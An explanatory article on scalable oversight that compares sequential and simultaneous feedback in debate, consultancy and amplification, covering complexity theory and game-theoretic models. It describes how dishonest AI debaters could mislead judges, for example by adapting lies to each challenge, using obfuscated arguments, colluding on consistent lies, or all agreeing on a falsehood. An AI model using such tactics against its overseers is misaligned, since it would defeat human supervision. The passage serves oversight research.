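# Sequential and simultaneous feedback in overseeing AI systems on tasks too hard to judge directly

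## What counts as an oracle, and where the order of feedback matters

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when they do work that people cannot judge accurately by themselves. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. People rate the system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely, so the method is limited by the accuracy of the ratings. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the idea behind scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones where human judgement is reliable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the name to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

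Reducing a hard judgement to easier ones means choosing an order for them. In sequential feedback, each stage depends on the ones before, while in simultaneous feedback, people or systems respond at the same time without seeing each other's contributions. The choice affects how much human time a scheme uses and how easily a dishonest system can get a false claim accepted.

### One report, three ways of judging it

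*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. The agent receives a question and some data, and returns code and a long paper. Along the way it makes many decisions that nobody specified in advance, and it should follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the analysis around the most surprising one. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) notes that an agent can produce a fluent report in minutes, but tracing its claims back to evidence is slow. A single report may contain hundreds of claims, and checking one can take hours, according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026).

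In the simplest form of feedback, a reviewer reads the report and gives it one overall score. The developer needs only one judgement per report, but the reviewer either spends weeks on it or scores only what is easy to see.

A reviewer could instead check randomly chosen claims separately, or share them out among colleagues who work at the same time. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much such a check shows when it finds no errors. If two claims in a 10-claim report are false, a reviewer who checks five at random will find nothing wrong 22% of the time. If two claims in an 80-claim report are false, that figure rises to 88%. A reviewer who starts from even odds that an 80-claim report is sound has to check 40 claims and find no errors to be 80% sure of it. These figures assume that the reviewer judges every checked claim correctly, which is optimistic.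 Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the material. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of those claims correctly. Checking claims separately can also miss the subgroup trick, since every statistic in the paper may be correct.

The third arrangement is a chain, in which each question depends on the earlier answers. The reviewer checks the headline result, sees that it holds for only one subgroup, asks why the agent chose that subgroup, learns that it tried 300, and asks to see the other 299. A list of questions written beforehand would not have included that last request. A chain can also save effort. If a trustworthy assistant could tell the reviewer which half of an 80-claim report contained a fault, then which half of that half, and so on, seven answers would narrow the search to a single claim. But if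 an early answer were wrong, every later question would be about the wrong part of the report.

Huang and colleagues found some evidence that judging in stages, with earlier judgements deciding what comes next, can work better than judging once on material fixed in advance. Their specialists returned to the labels over four rounds. Whenever an AI checker's verdict differed from the current label, the checker submitted evidence and the specialist ruled on the dispute. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. But each round also brought in a stronger AI checker with new evidence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the order of the judgements.

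### Oracles and judges

An oracle is any source of judgement that a training scheme can use. It is usually a person, but a model can take that role. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models in place of human judges. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained a model to imitate an expert's decisions so that the expert could make fewer of them.

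The term "oracle" comes from the theory of computation, where it means a black box that answers a machine's query in a single step without revealing how the answer was produced. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the oracle is a function that takes a string of bits and returns one bit, a yes or a no. It represents human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. In a variant of the model, the oracle answers at random, with each answer drawn independently, to capture some of the fuzziness of human judgement.

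Theorists treat people as oracles because no full description of human judgement exists. The strongest classical methods for checking a powerful but untrusted computer need a full description of the computation, which they rewrite as algebra. To apply these methods to human judgement, one would have to "read the code" that implements it, as Li and colleagues put it. A black box can only be asked questions, so the number of questions is the natural measure of human effort.

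A formal oracle is an imperfect model of human judges because it is either correct by definition or wrong at random, whereas people make the same mistakes repeatedly and in the same direction. In a post on systematic human error for the UK institute, Irving states the theory's assumption that some full checking process, with a human oracle to consult, would give a safe answer if anyone had the resources to run it to the end. If people would be misled even then, a protocol that faithfully shortens the process will reproduce the mistake.

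Writers on AI safety also use "oracle" for an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions, the subject of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012). The meaning here is nearly the reverse, because in the training schemes below AI systems produce the answers and the oracle judges them.

The judge is the person or weaker model whose verdict becomes the feedback. In formal work, the judge is called the verifier and the arguing systems are called provers. Strictly, the verifier is a procedure that decides which questions to ask, and the oracle is whatever answers them. A human judge who reads a debate and names a winner does both jobs.

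### The schemes

Ordinary human feedback is the baseline. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modelling, in which a user's feedback trains a reward model that then scores an agent as it learns. The user has to recognise a good result but doesn't have to know how to produce one. This helps on many tasks, but not when the user cannot recognise a good result.

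In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They then make short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The method relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question in any particular setting. If this holds, the judge does not have to examine every argument, because each debater has a reason to focus on the weakest point in the other's case.

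In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer with no opponent, and the judge questions it before accepting or rejecting the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Julian Michael and colleagues with introducing it in 2023 as a comparison for debate, and notes that it resembles everyday use, in which a person decides whether to believe one model. Experimenters often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues concede probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Their "open" version lets the consultant choose its side, and the comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also does not force the consultant to defend a false answer.

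Iterated amplification starts with a question that a person cannot answer but can break into easier subquestions. The person poses these to copies of the current model, which have no side to defend as debaters do, and combines their answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

Recursive reward modelling trains assistants from human feedback on easier tasks, then uses them to help people judge harder tasks. Leike and colleagues give an example close to the report above. To train an agent that writes research papers, they would first train another to review whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reflects the results. They regard this as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. Both methods have been tested far less than debate, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists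 them among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

### Four places where order enters

People who call a scheme "sequential" may have any of four things in mind, and the four can vary separately.

The most visible ordering is that of the arguers' turns. Kenton and colleagues ran debates of three rounds by default and defined two settings. With simultaneous turns, both debaters see only the transcript of earlier rounds when they write their arguments. With sequential turns, the second debater also sees what the first has just written. A three-round debate with simultaneous turns is still sequential between rounds. Only a one-round debate can be simultaneous throughout, and even then the judge reads one argument before the other.

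In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. This exchange takes two rounds if the debaters take turns, but three if they move simultaneously, because Bob then can't answer the passport objection in the round in which Alice raises it. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous moves as one way to remove any advantage from speaking first or last, but warned that the resulting game might be noisier or harder to learn. In the formal definition Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, both debaters send a message in every round, and turn-taking is the special case in which they alternate sending empty messages.

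A judge's query is adaptive if its choice depends on earlier answers, and queries are non-adaptive if someone could write them all down in advance. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, sort the queries in a computation into levels, where a query may depend only on answers from lower levels. The judge can send all the queries in a level at once, so the number of rounds depends on the number of levels rather than the number of queries. The random check of five claims has one level, while the pursuit of the missing subgroups has a level for every follow-up question.

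In a basic debate, the judge hardly needs to adapt, because they give only one verdict, at the end. The debaters adapt to each other until the dispute narrows to a small point, which the judge decides. In amplification the person adapts more, since the answer to one subquestion may shape the next. Irving and colleagues describe the same contrast in training, where debate gets feedback on the whole game and amplification gets it at each step. They add that designers can move either scheme towards the other.

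The order in which players commit to strategies also matters, though it is less visible than the order in which they speak. A strategy is a rule for what to say in every possible situation, so debaters who speak in turn may still have chosen their strategies at the same time. If they choose at once, the stable outcomes are Nash equilibria, in which neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. If one commits first and the other chooses a strategy in response, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The difference affects what a proof establishes. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier protocol called prover-estimator debate guarantees only that for each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has some winning reply, which may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. In their own protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, so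 it doesn't matter who commits first.

The stages of training can also be sequential or simultaneous. In principle, recursive reward modelling trains each assistant before the agent it will help to judge. Leike and colleagues expect that in practice it may make more sense to train all the agents jointly, so that each learns on the cases it will meet. Christiano and colleagues also run the parts of amplification in parallel, but the learning still happens in order, because the person cannot build good answers to hard questions until the model can handle easy ones.

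| Scheme | Arguers' turns | Judge's queries | Commitment to strategies | Stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-verdict human feedback | None | One verdict per output | No opposing player | Reward model and agent learn together |
| Debate | Sequential or simultaneous within a round; sequential between rounds | Usually one verdict at the end | At once in self-play; leader and follower in some proofs | One continuous process |
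| Iterated amplification | No opposing arguers | Sequential: a later subquestion may depend on an earlier answer | No opposing player | Sequential in effect, though the parts run in parallel |
| Recursive reward modelling | None required | Verdict follows the assistants' reports | Assistants fixed first if trained in order; otherwise open | Sequential in the basic design; joint training possible |

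### Cost and reliability

We can compare these arrangements on two measures. One is resource use, which covers the number of judgements, the time a judge spends on each, the computation the AI systems use, and the time everyone waits for the result.

A protocol can require little human judgment but a great deal of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine training a model to write legal contracts, where an expert who reads an entire contract has produced one label at great expense. They aim for a protocol that shows the expert a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract is. Only the verifier's queries require human judgment, because the debaters predict what a person would say from what they have already learned. But if every claim splits into 99 sub-claims and the splitting goes three levels deep, the full tree has 970,299 endpoints. Li and colleagues point out that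 the 2023 protocol could settle such a dispute with one query to the human oracle, while the computation would still grow with the size of the whole tree.

The clearest drawback of sequential feedback is waiting time. Seven reviewers can answer seven independent one-hour questions in one hour, but if each question depends on the previous answer, the work takes seven hours no matter how many reviewers are available.

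Reliability is how often the final feedback is right, both in general and when an AI system is trying to mislead the judge. Experiments measure it as judge accuracy on questions with known answers. Theoretical work divides it into completeness, which means that a true claim can be made to pass, and soundness, which means that no false claim can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition requires each to hold with probability above one half against an opponent with unlimited computing time.

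A judge's average accuracy can hide a failure of soundness. When Kenton and colleagues let a strong model choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 88% of the reading-comprehension questions. A judge who always agreed with the model would have been 88% accurate without catching any errors, and training on that judge's verdicts would have rewarded all of the model's mistakes.

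## What turn-taking adds in complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts questions by how much computation they take to answer. A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no questions that a judge with limited resources can settle with a particular kind of help. The judge is usually limited to polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Such a judge can test whether one 100-digit number is prime, but can't test every 100-digit number in turn, because there are ten times as many numbers to test with each extra digit.

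Irving and colleagues used these classes to argue that debate could let a judge supervise far more capable systems. They replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure, H, which reads a statement and returns one bit, and they gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They then worked out which questions H can settle as the debaters say more.

### The ladder from P to PSPACE

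With no help, the judge computes H(q) for a question q. The questions a judge can settle this way form the class P.

Suppose a university asks whether 200 exams can fit into ten time slots without a clash for any student. Finding a timetable may be very hard, but if an AI system offers a timetable x, the judge can easily check that it works. Questions of this kind form the class NP. The answer to such a question q is yes exactly when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that there exists an x that the judge H accepts.

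Letting an opponent reply further expands the set of questions the judge can decide. Suppose a railway asks whether any timetable would keep running whatever combination of trains broke down. The judge can test one timetable against one combination, but there are too many combinations to try. Alice, who argues for yes, proposes a timetable x, and Bob tries to name a combination of breakdowns y that would stop it from running. The answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that the judge accepts some timetable whatever Bob replies. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P, or "sigma-two-P".

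Each additional statement adds a "there exists" if Alice makes it or a "for all" if Bob does. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues matched each step to a way of training AI systems.

| Help the judge receives | Condition for "yes" | Class | Comparable training method |
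|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| One proposal | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| A proposal and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n of alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many alternating statements | The same, with n growing with the question | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

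Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Complexity theorists widely believe that each is also strictly larger, but this is unproven.

Ashok Chandra and colleagues proved the match between alternating games and PSPACE, and *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) begins its survey of the field with this result. One half of the proof shows that debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can determine who would win by going through all the possible debates one at a time and erasing each before starting the next, so it never needs much more memory than a single transcript does.

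Lecture slides from the University of Washington sketch the other half. A machine with polynomial memory may run for an exponential number of steps, but its memory at any one moment is short enough to write down. Alice claims that the machine answers yes and states what its memory holds halfway through the run. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error. Bob picks a half, Alice states what the memory holds midway through that half, and they continue until a single step remains for H to check. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100 rounds.

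### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are below some large number. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are 18. The judge asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range, and Bob challenges the half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob challenges |
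|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 48–55, 2 in 56–63 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 48–51, 1 in 52–55 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 48–49, 0 in 50–51 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 48, 1 at 49 | 49 |

Alice must now claim that 49 is prime. The judge sees that it is 7 × 7, and Bob wins. The judge has checked six sums and tested one number instead of testing all 64. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the roughly 10³⁰ numbers up to 100 bits long takes 100 rounds. The fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁵ steps. If Alice gives the true total and splits it truthfully, Bob has no winning challenge.

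Each step depends on the one before, because Bob can't tell which half to challenge until Alice has split her count. She could have hidden the extra prime at any of the 46 non-primes in the range. If Bob had to write down all his challenges beforehand, they would lead to a single number, so he would catch her about once in 46 debates if she chose her hiding place at random. In a range of 10³⁰ numbers, he would almost never catch her. Alice could instead publish her count for every sub-range at the start, so that Bob could point straight to a false one. That takes 127 counts for the small range, but more than anyone could write down for the large one.

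The example also shows how much the theory assumes about the debaters, since Bob has to know the true count for every range that comes up. If neither debater can count the primes in a range of 10³⁰ numbers, Bob may be sure that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half to challenge, which is how an obfuscated argument succeeds. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which compares several training schemes in terms of complexity theory, similarly notes that without the assumption of optimal play, debate covers only what a polynomial-time human can verify, which is the level of NP.

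Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to handle everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, the strength of the models and the quality of their training would set the limit, rather than the judge's feedback. They also point out that the halving method fails for processes that involve chance. If every step of a simulation includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, and Bob has no false step to challenge.

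### Both sides speak at once

Now suppose that Alice and Bob each submit one statement without seeing the other's. The questions that a judge can settle this way form the class S₂P, where the S stands for "symmetric". A question belongs to S₂P if some polynomial-time judge H meets two conditions:

- If the answer is yes, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, so Alice has a statement that wins whatever Bob submits.
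- If the answer is no, ∃y ∀x H(q, x, y) = 0, so Bob has a statement that wins whatever Alice submits.

The first condition is the same as for Σ₂P. The two classes differ in the "no" case, where Σ₂P requires only that ∀x ∃y H(q, x, y) = 0. This lets Bob choose a different reply to each proposal, whereas in S₂P he needs one statement that defeats every proposal. If no railway timetable is robust, each timetable has some combination of breakdowns that makes it fail, but there may be no single combination that makes them all fail. In that case, Bob can be sure of winning only if he sees Alice's timetable before he chooses the breakdowns.

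For other questions, neither side needs to see the other's statement. Suppose the question is whether the shortest tour of 30 cities goes directly from Paris to Rome. Alice submits the shortest tour she can find that includes this leg, Bob submits the shortest he can find without it, and the judge compares their lengths. Ties aside, the honest debater can win by submitting the shortest tour, whatever the other side submits. Simultaneous statements are enough when one answer beats all others, but not when the right objection depends on what the other side has proposed.

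Every question in S₂P is also in Σ₂P and in the mirror-image class, where Bob speaks first. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (Ghosh and Watrous, 2020) cites a tighter limit, that S₂P lies inside ZPP^NP. This is the class of questions that a randomised procedure can answer without error, in polynomial time on average, if it can consult an oracle for NP. A judge who sees a single simultaneous exchange can therefore answer no more questions than such a procedure can.

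Letting the players choose their statements at random doesn't enlarge the class. Ghosh and Watrous explain that a player can always do nearly as well by choosing at random from a list of polynomial length, so the player could send the whole list and the judge could try every pairing. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, ties S₂P more closely to simultaneous play. It considers games whose payoff tables are too large to write out, but whose entries can each be computed by a small circuit. Estimating how far such a game favours one player is, in a technical sense, as hard as any problem of the S₂P type.

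These limits apply only when each side speaks once. When both sides speak simultaneously over many rounds, a judge can reproduce turn-taking by ignoring Bob's message in odd rounds and Alice's in even ones. The debate can therefore still decide every problem in PSPACE, although it may need twice as many rounds.

### Private questions in place of turns

A judge can get much more out of simultaneous answers by first asking each side a question that the other can't see. In a refereed game, the judge sends private messages to two opposed players, receives their private answers, and may repeat this before naming a winner. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved that with a single exchange of this kind, the judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many exchanges, the judge can settle exactly those in EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. *Short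 Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) sets out both results. The label RG(1) refers to the game without questions in Ghosh and Watrous's paper, but to the game with one exchange in Feige and Kilian's.

One round of private questions can therefore replace a long public debate, because order and secrecy both control what each side knows when it answers. In the prime debate, Alice has to split her count before she learns which half Bob will challenge. If she knew his challenges in advance, she could give true counts for the halves he would challenge and put the error elsewhere. A judge who asks everything at once can also keep her from knowing where to put the error, by not telling her what Bob has to answer.

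Secrecy alone isn't enough, since a judge who tested a random number from 0 to 63 would be unlikely to pick 49. Feige and Kilian also used a form of arithmetisation, a technique that rewrites a computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so an error that affected only one number in the original shows up almost everywhere in the rewritten version, where a random question will probably expose it.

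Arithmetisation also lets a single prover, with no opponent, convince a judge of any true PSPACE claim over many rounds of random questions. With an opponent, the judge can finish in one round. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010), a lone prover can't do this in one round unless the hierarchy of Σ classes collapses to one of its lower levels.

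Arithmetisation can't be used with human judges, because it needs a full description of how the judge decides, and none exists for people. Debate by halves doesn't need one, because the judge only decides the small question left at the end. Private questions also require debaters who can't see each other's messages. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. This is harmless in an open debate, where both sides already see every message, but it would reveal a private question to the other debater.

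### Cross-examination

Turn-taking can help a liar as well as an honest challenger, because the liar can adjust the story to each challenge. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She says three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the first half, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Each list is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but together they count 5 twice.

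In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues measured how much a liar gains from being able to adapt its story. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge and saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit and could win with any wrong one. With four pixels, the honest player won 85.2% and 59.7% of the time, respectively.

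Cross-examination, which grew out of debates between people, removes this freedom. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, and the copy can't communicate with the Alice who is still arguing. He asks which half the number 5 belongs to. The copy doesn't know which half he will challenge, so it can't tailor its answer to the challenge. If it says the first half, Alice's count for the second half is wrong. If it says the second, her count for the first is wrong, and if it says both, the two counts don't add up to the total. If two copies disagree, Bob shows their answers to the judge.

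Bob could have settled this case by asking Alice what she meant. Cross-examination matters more when a full definition would be too long for the debate. In the formal version, the dispute is about a machine with exponentially large memory. Alice can't write down the memory's contents at the midpoint, and a vague description may seem to fit both halves of the run even when no actual memory state would. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, Alice is as committed as if she had written out the whole record before the debate began, and Bob can find the step where it breaks the machine's rules.

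NEXP is the class of questions with a checkable proof of exponential length. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* places debate with cross-examination at NEXP and ordinary debate at PSPACE. Older results make this rise plausible. Gutoski's 2010 paper recounts that a judge who questions cooperating provers can settle exactly the questions in NEXP if the provers can't communicate, and that two provers and one exchange are enough. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) characterises NEXP through games in which players may have imperfect information or forget their own earlier moves. A player who forgets earlier moves is in much the same position as a copy who never saw them.

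It is less clear whether a training process could find the honest strategy. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and such a game may have no stable outcome. UK AISI lists it as an open problem whether cross-examination could be added to prover-estimator debate and whether results about multiple provers would help.

### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

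All these results concern a finished game between players who know exactly how the judge will decide. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that these results leave out the central problem, because debate is supposed to be a training method. A proof that the honest side has a winning strategy doesn't show that a model can find it. They also doubt that AI systems will outdo people by solving the hardest cases of PSPACE problems, and think it more likely that the systems will have learned things about the world that people haven't.

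In Lechner and colleagues' model, a new question arrives in each round. A Proposer predicts the answer, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict on the exchange. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to some set of possible judges, so they have to learn how the actual judge decides. Nobody tells them the true answer. The researchers count how often the Proposer's prediction is wrong.

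Lechner and colleagues first show that the usual goal of winning can leave errors uncorrected. In their example, the same question comes up every round, and the Proposer can support its answer with either of two arguments. With the first, the judge gives the true answer whatever the Responder says, and with the second, the judge repeats the Responder's answer. A Responder that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to object, since in the worst case it loses every round anyway. If it always agrees, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the second argument wins every round and never corrects itself. The chance of starting this way is one in four, so on average at least a quarter of all predictions are wrong. The researchers fix this by scoring the Responder only on rounds it could have won. It then always objects, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however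 many rounds there are.

Even with this scoring, opposed debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. Lechner and colleagues construct a case where the judge's first verdict on a particular question reveals the answer. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, but an opposed pair can be wrong in half of all rounds. The Proposer in this example ignores the verdict and keeps guessing. This strategy still counts as optimal because the Proposer could have lost just as many rounds on other questions. But a Proposer that used the verdict would also count as optimal, so the example shows only that opposed debaters can fail this way, not that they must.

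Their results on unreliable judges are more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, a small share of false labels eventually causes only a similar share of mistakes. In debate, false verdicts can multiply the number of mistakes. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments, at most one of them would make the judge say yes, and the debaters can try two per round. With a reliable judge, they can try all 40 in 20 rounds, and they make ten mistakes if they alternate between predicting yes and no. If the judge can wrongly say no five times, they have to try every argument six times to be sure, which takes 120 rounds. In general, if the best learner for a set of judges makes d mistakes when every verdict is right, k wrong verdicts can raise that number to the order of k × d. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised method that makes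 at most 16kd mistakes on average.

These are worst cases, with examples designed to be difficult and errors placed where they do the most harm. The cooperating debaters are also idealised. They work together to minimise mistakes about the true answer, but the feedback never includes that answer, so a developer could not directly reward them for doing so. Irving and colleagues rejected a scheme that rewards both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

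## Who moves or commits first: results from game theory and economics

When debaters take turns, later speakers can answer earlier ones, but nobody can answer the last. Going first may also help, since an opening statement can shape how the judge sees what follows. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that some real debates might favour the first speaker for this reason, but in their mathematical model any advantage goes to the second.

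Irving and colleagues found a last-mover advantage in their experiment with handwritten digits. With four pixels and a liar that could change which false digit it claimed, the honest player won 68.4% of games when it moved second and only 51.0% when it moved first. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest player won 86.7% moving second and 83.8% moving first, so making the liar commit removed most of the benefit of moving last. The second player has the advantage because it can use any winning strategy available to the first player by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel.

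### The value of the last word

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the world is a long list of features, and the correct answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every feature choose their answers at the same time. They then take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Each debater scores higher the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with the opponent's answer.

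One debater therefore wants to push the judge's belief, b, up and the other wants to push it down. Kovařík and Carey's result rests on a general inequality:

max min … max min b ≤ min max … min max b

The left side is the value when the debater pushing upwards speaks first, and the right side is the value when that debater speaks second. Any answer between the two values is optimal, so the wider the gap, the less the debate settles. If the gap is δ, the debate can be wrong by at least δ/2.

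Suppose a lamp is on if an odd number of its 20 switches are up. All 20 are up, but the judge believes that switches are rarely up. Each time a debater reveals that a switch is up, the judge assumes no others are and changes their mind about whether the lamp is on. The final speaker can therefore choose the verdict, either revealing another switch to change it or saying something irrelevant to keep it.

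Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speakers as a test. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. A stable result doesn't show that the debate is accurate, though, because the judge may be equally wrong in both orders. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its cables are flawless, each debater can show the judge ten, and the judge thinks flawless cables are so rare that even one unseen cable is probably faulty. The debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe then only has to avoid showing any cables, and the judge will call a safe bridge unsafe whoever speaks last. In general, Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough when the answer depends on at most N features, but that with N + 1 features the error can be as large as possible.

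Having the last word helps in their model only when one argument changes how much another counts. When each piece of evidence counts independently, as the pros and cons of a car roughly do, each debater shows its strongest items and the judge adds up their weights, so order doesn't matter. The judge may still be wrong, because one side may have more evidence that it had no time to show.

Irving and colleagues list three remedies for an advantage from speaking first or last, each with a drawback. The first is simultaneous moves, which may be harder to learn because good play can depend partly on guessing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to choose at random, whereas in a game with open turns a player can always find a best move by looking ahead. The second is to hold two debates, one in each order, which doubles what the judge has to read. The third is a handicap,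 as in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. A handicap in debate would need a judge who gives graded scores, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask for them.

Kovařík and Carey draw the order at random, which adds no work for the judge. Like the other remedies, this makes the contest fair to the debaters without necessarily making the verdict more accurate. In the lamp debate, a random order makes the verdict random too. Holding the debate in both orders at least shows the judge that the answer depends on the order.

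### Choosing sides in turn

Debaters may also choose their answers in turn. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies a model in which several AI agents know the correct answer to a question with two possible answers, and each announces an answer after hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human accepts the answer. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its answer over many rounds, and the human picks the better-supported answer. One agent, drawn at random from those that gave this answer, receives a reward. The agents care mostly about the reward and very slightly about whether the human is right.

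When two agents answer in turn and the truth is a little easier to argue for, the first agent tells the truth because it foresees how the second will respond. If the first lies, the second can tell the truth, win the debate and take the whole reward. If the first tells the truth, the second would lose by disagreeing, so it agrees and has a 50% chance of the reward.

In a version with a third agent, all three would slightly prefer the human to be wrong. The side with two agents wins because it presents twice as much evidence. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome and sides with the lie. The second agent knows this, so if the first has told the truth, the second does better to lie and share the reward with the third than to agree and share it among three. The first agent therefore lies too, everyone agrees, and no debate takes place.

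Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues for larger groups. With an even number of agents, a tie is possible, so the outcome depends on which side is easier to argue for, while with an odd number it depends on what the agents slightly prefer. If the truth is harder to argue for but the agents slightly prefer that the human be right, the human gets the true answer with an odd number of agents and the false answer with an even number.

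Taking turns changes little with two agents, because telling the truth is each agent's best choice whatever the other does. When three agents choose at once, unanimous truth and unanimous lying are both stable, since any agent who deviated alone would lose. Taking turns determines which of the two happens. The model assumes that agents can always find evidence for either answer and can reason perfectly about everyone who speaks after them, so it is a poor basis for choosing the size of a panel. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that adding a third debater makes a two-sided debate safer.

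### Five facts and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked which order of speaking in a debate leads a listener to make the fewest wrong decisions. In their example, the right decision is the one that at least three of five facts support. Two debaters know all the facts and want opposite decisions. They can reveal facts that favour their own side but can't lie, and the listener has time for only two arguments in total. Each fact supports one side or the other, so there are 32 possible combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein count those in which the listener decides wrongly.

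If only one debater speaks and any two favourable facts are enough to win, the listener makes ten errors, one for each case in which exactly two facts favour the speaker. The listener can reduce this to four errors by requiring both facts to come from the group 1, 2, 3 or both from the group 4, 5. A debater with three favourable facts always has two in the same group and so still wins, while one with exactly two wins wrongly only in the four cases where both are in the same group.

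If both debaters speak at once, giving one fact each, the best rule leaves five errors. One such rule places the five facts in a circle and lets debater 2 win only by naming a neighbour of the fact that debater 1 names. Suppose facts 1 and 2 favour debater 1 and the other three favour debater 2, who should therefore win. Debater 2 needs fact 5 to beat fact 1 and fact 3 to beat fact 2, but has to guess which fact debater 1 will name, so the wrong side wins half the time. There are ten cases like this, and because each goes wrong half the time, together they count as five errors.

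If debater 2 hears debater 1's fact before replying, the best rule leaves three errors:

| Debater 1 reveals | Debater 2 wins by revealing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
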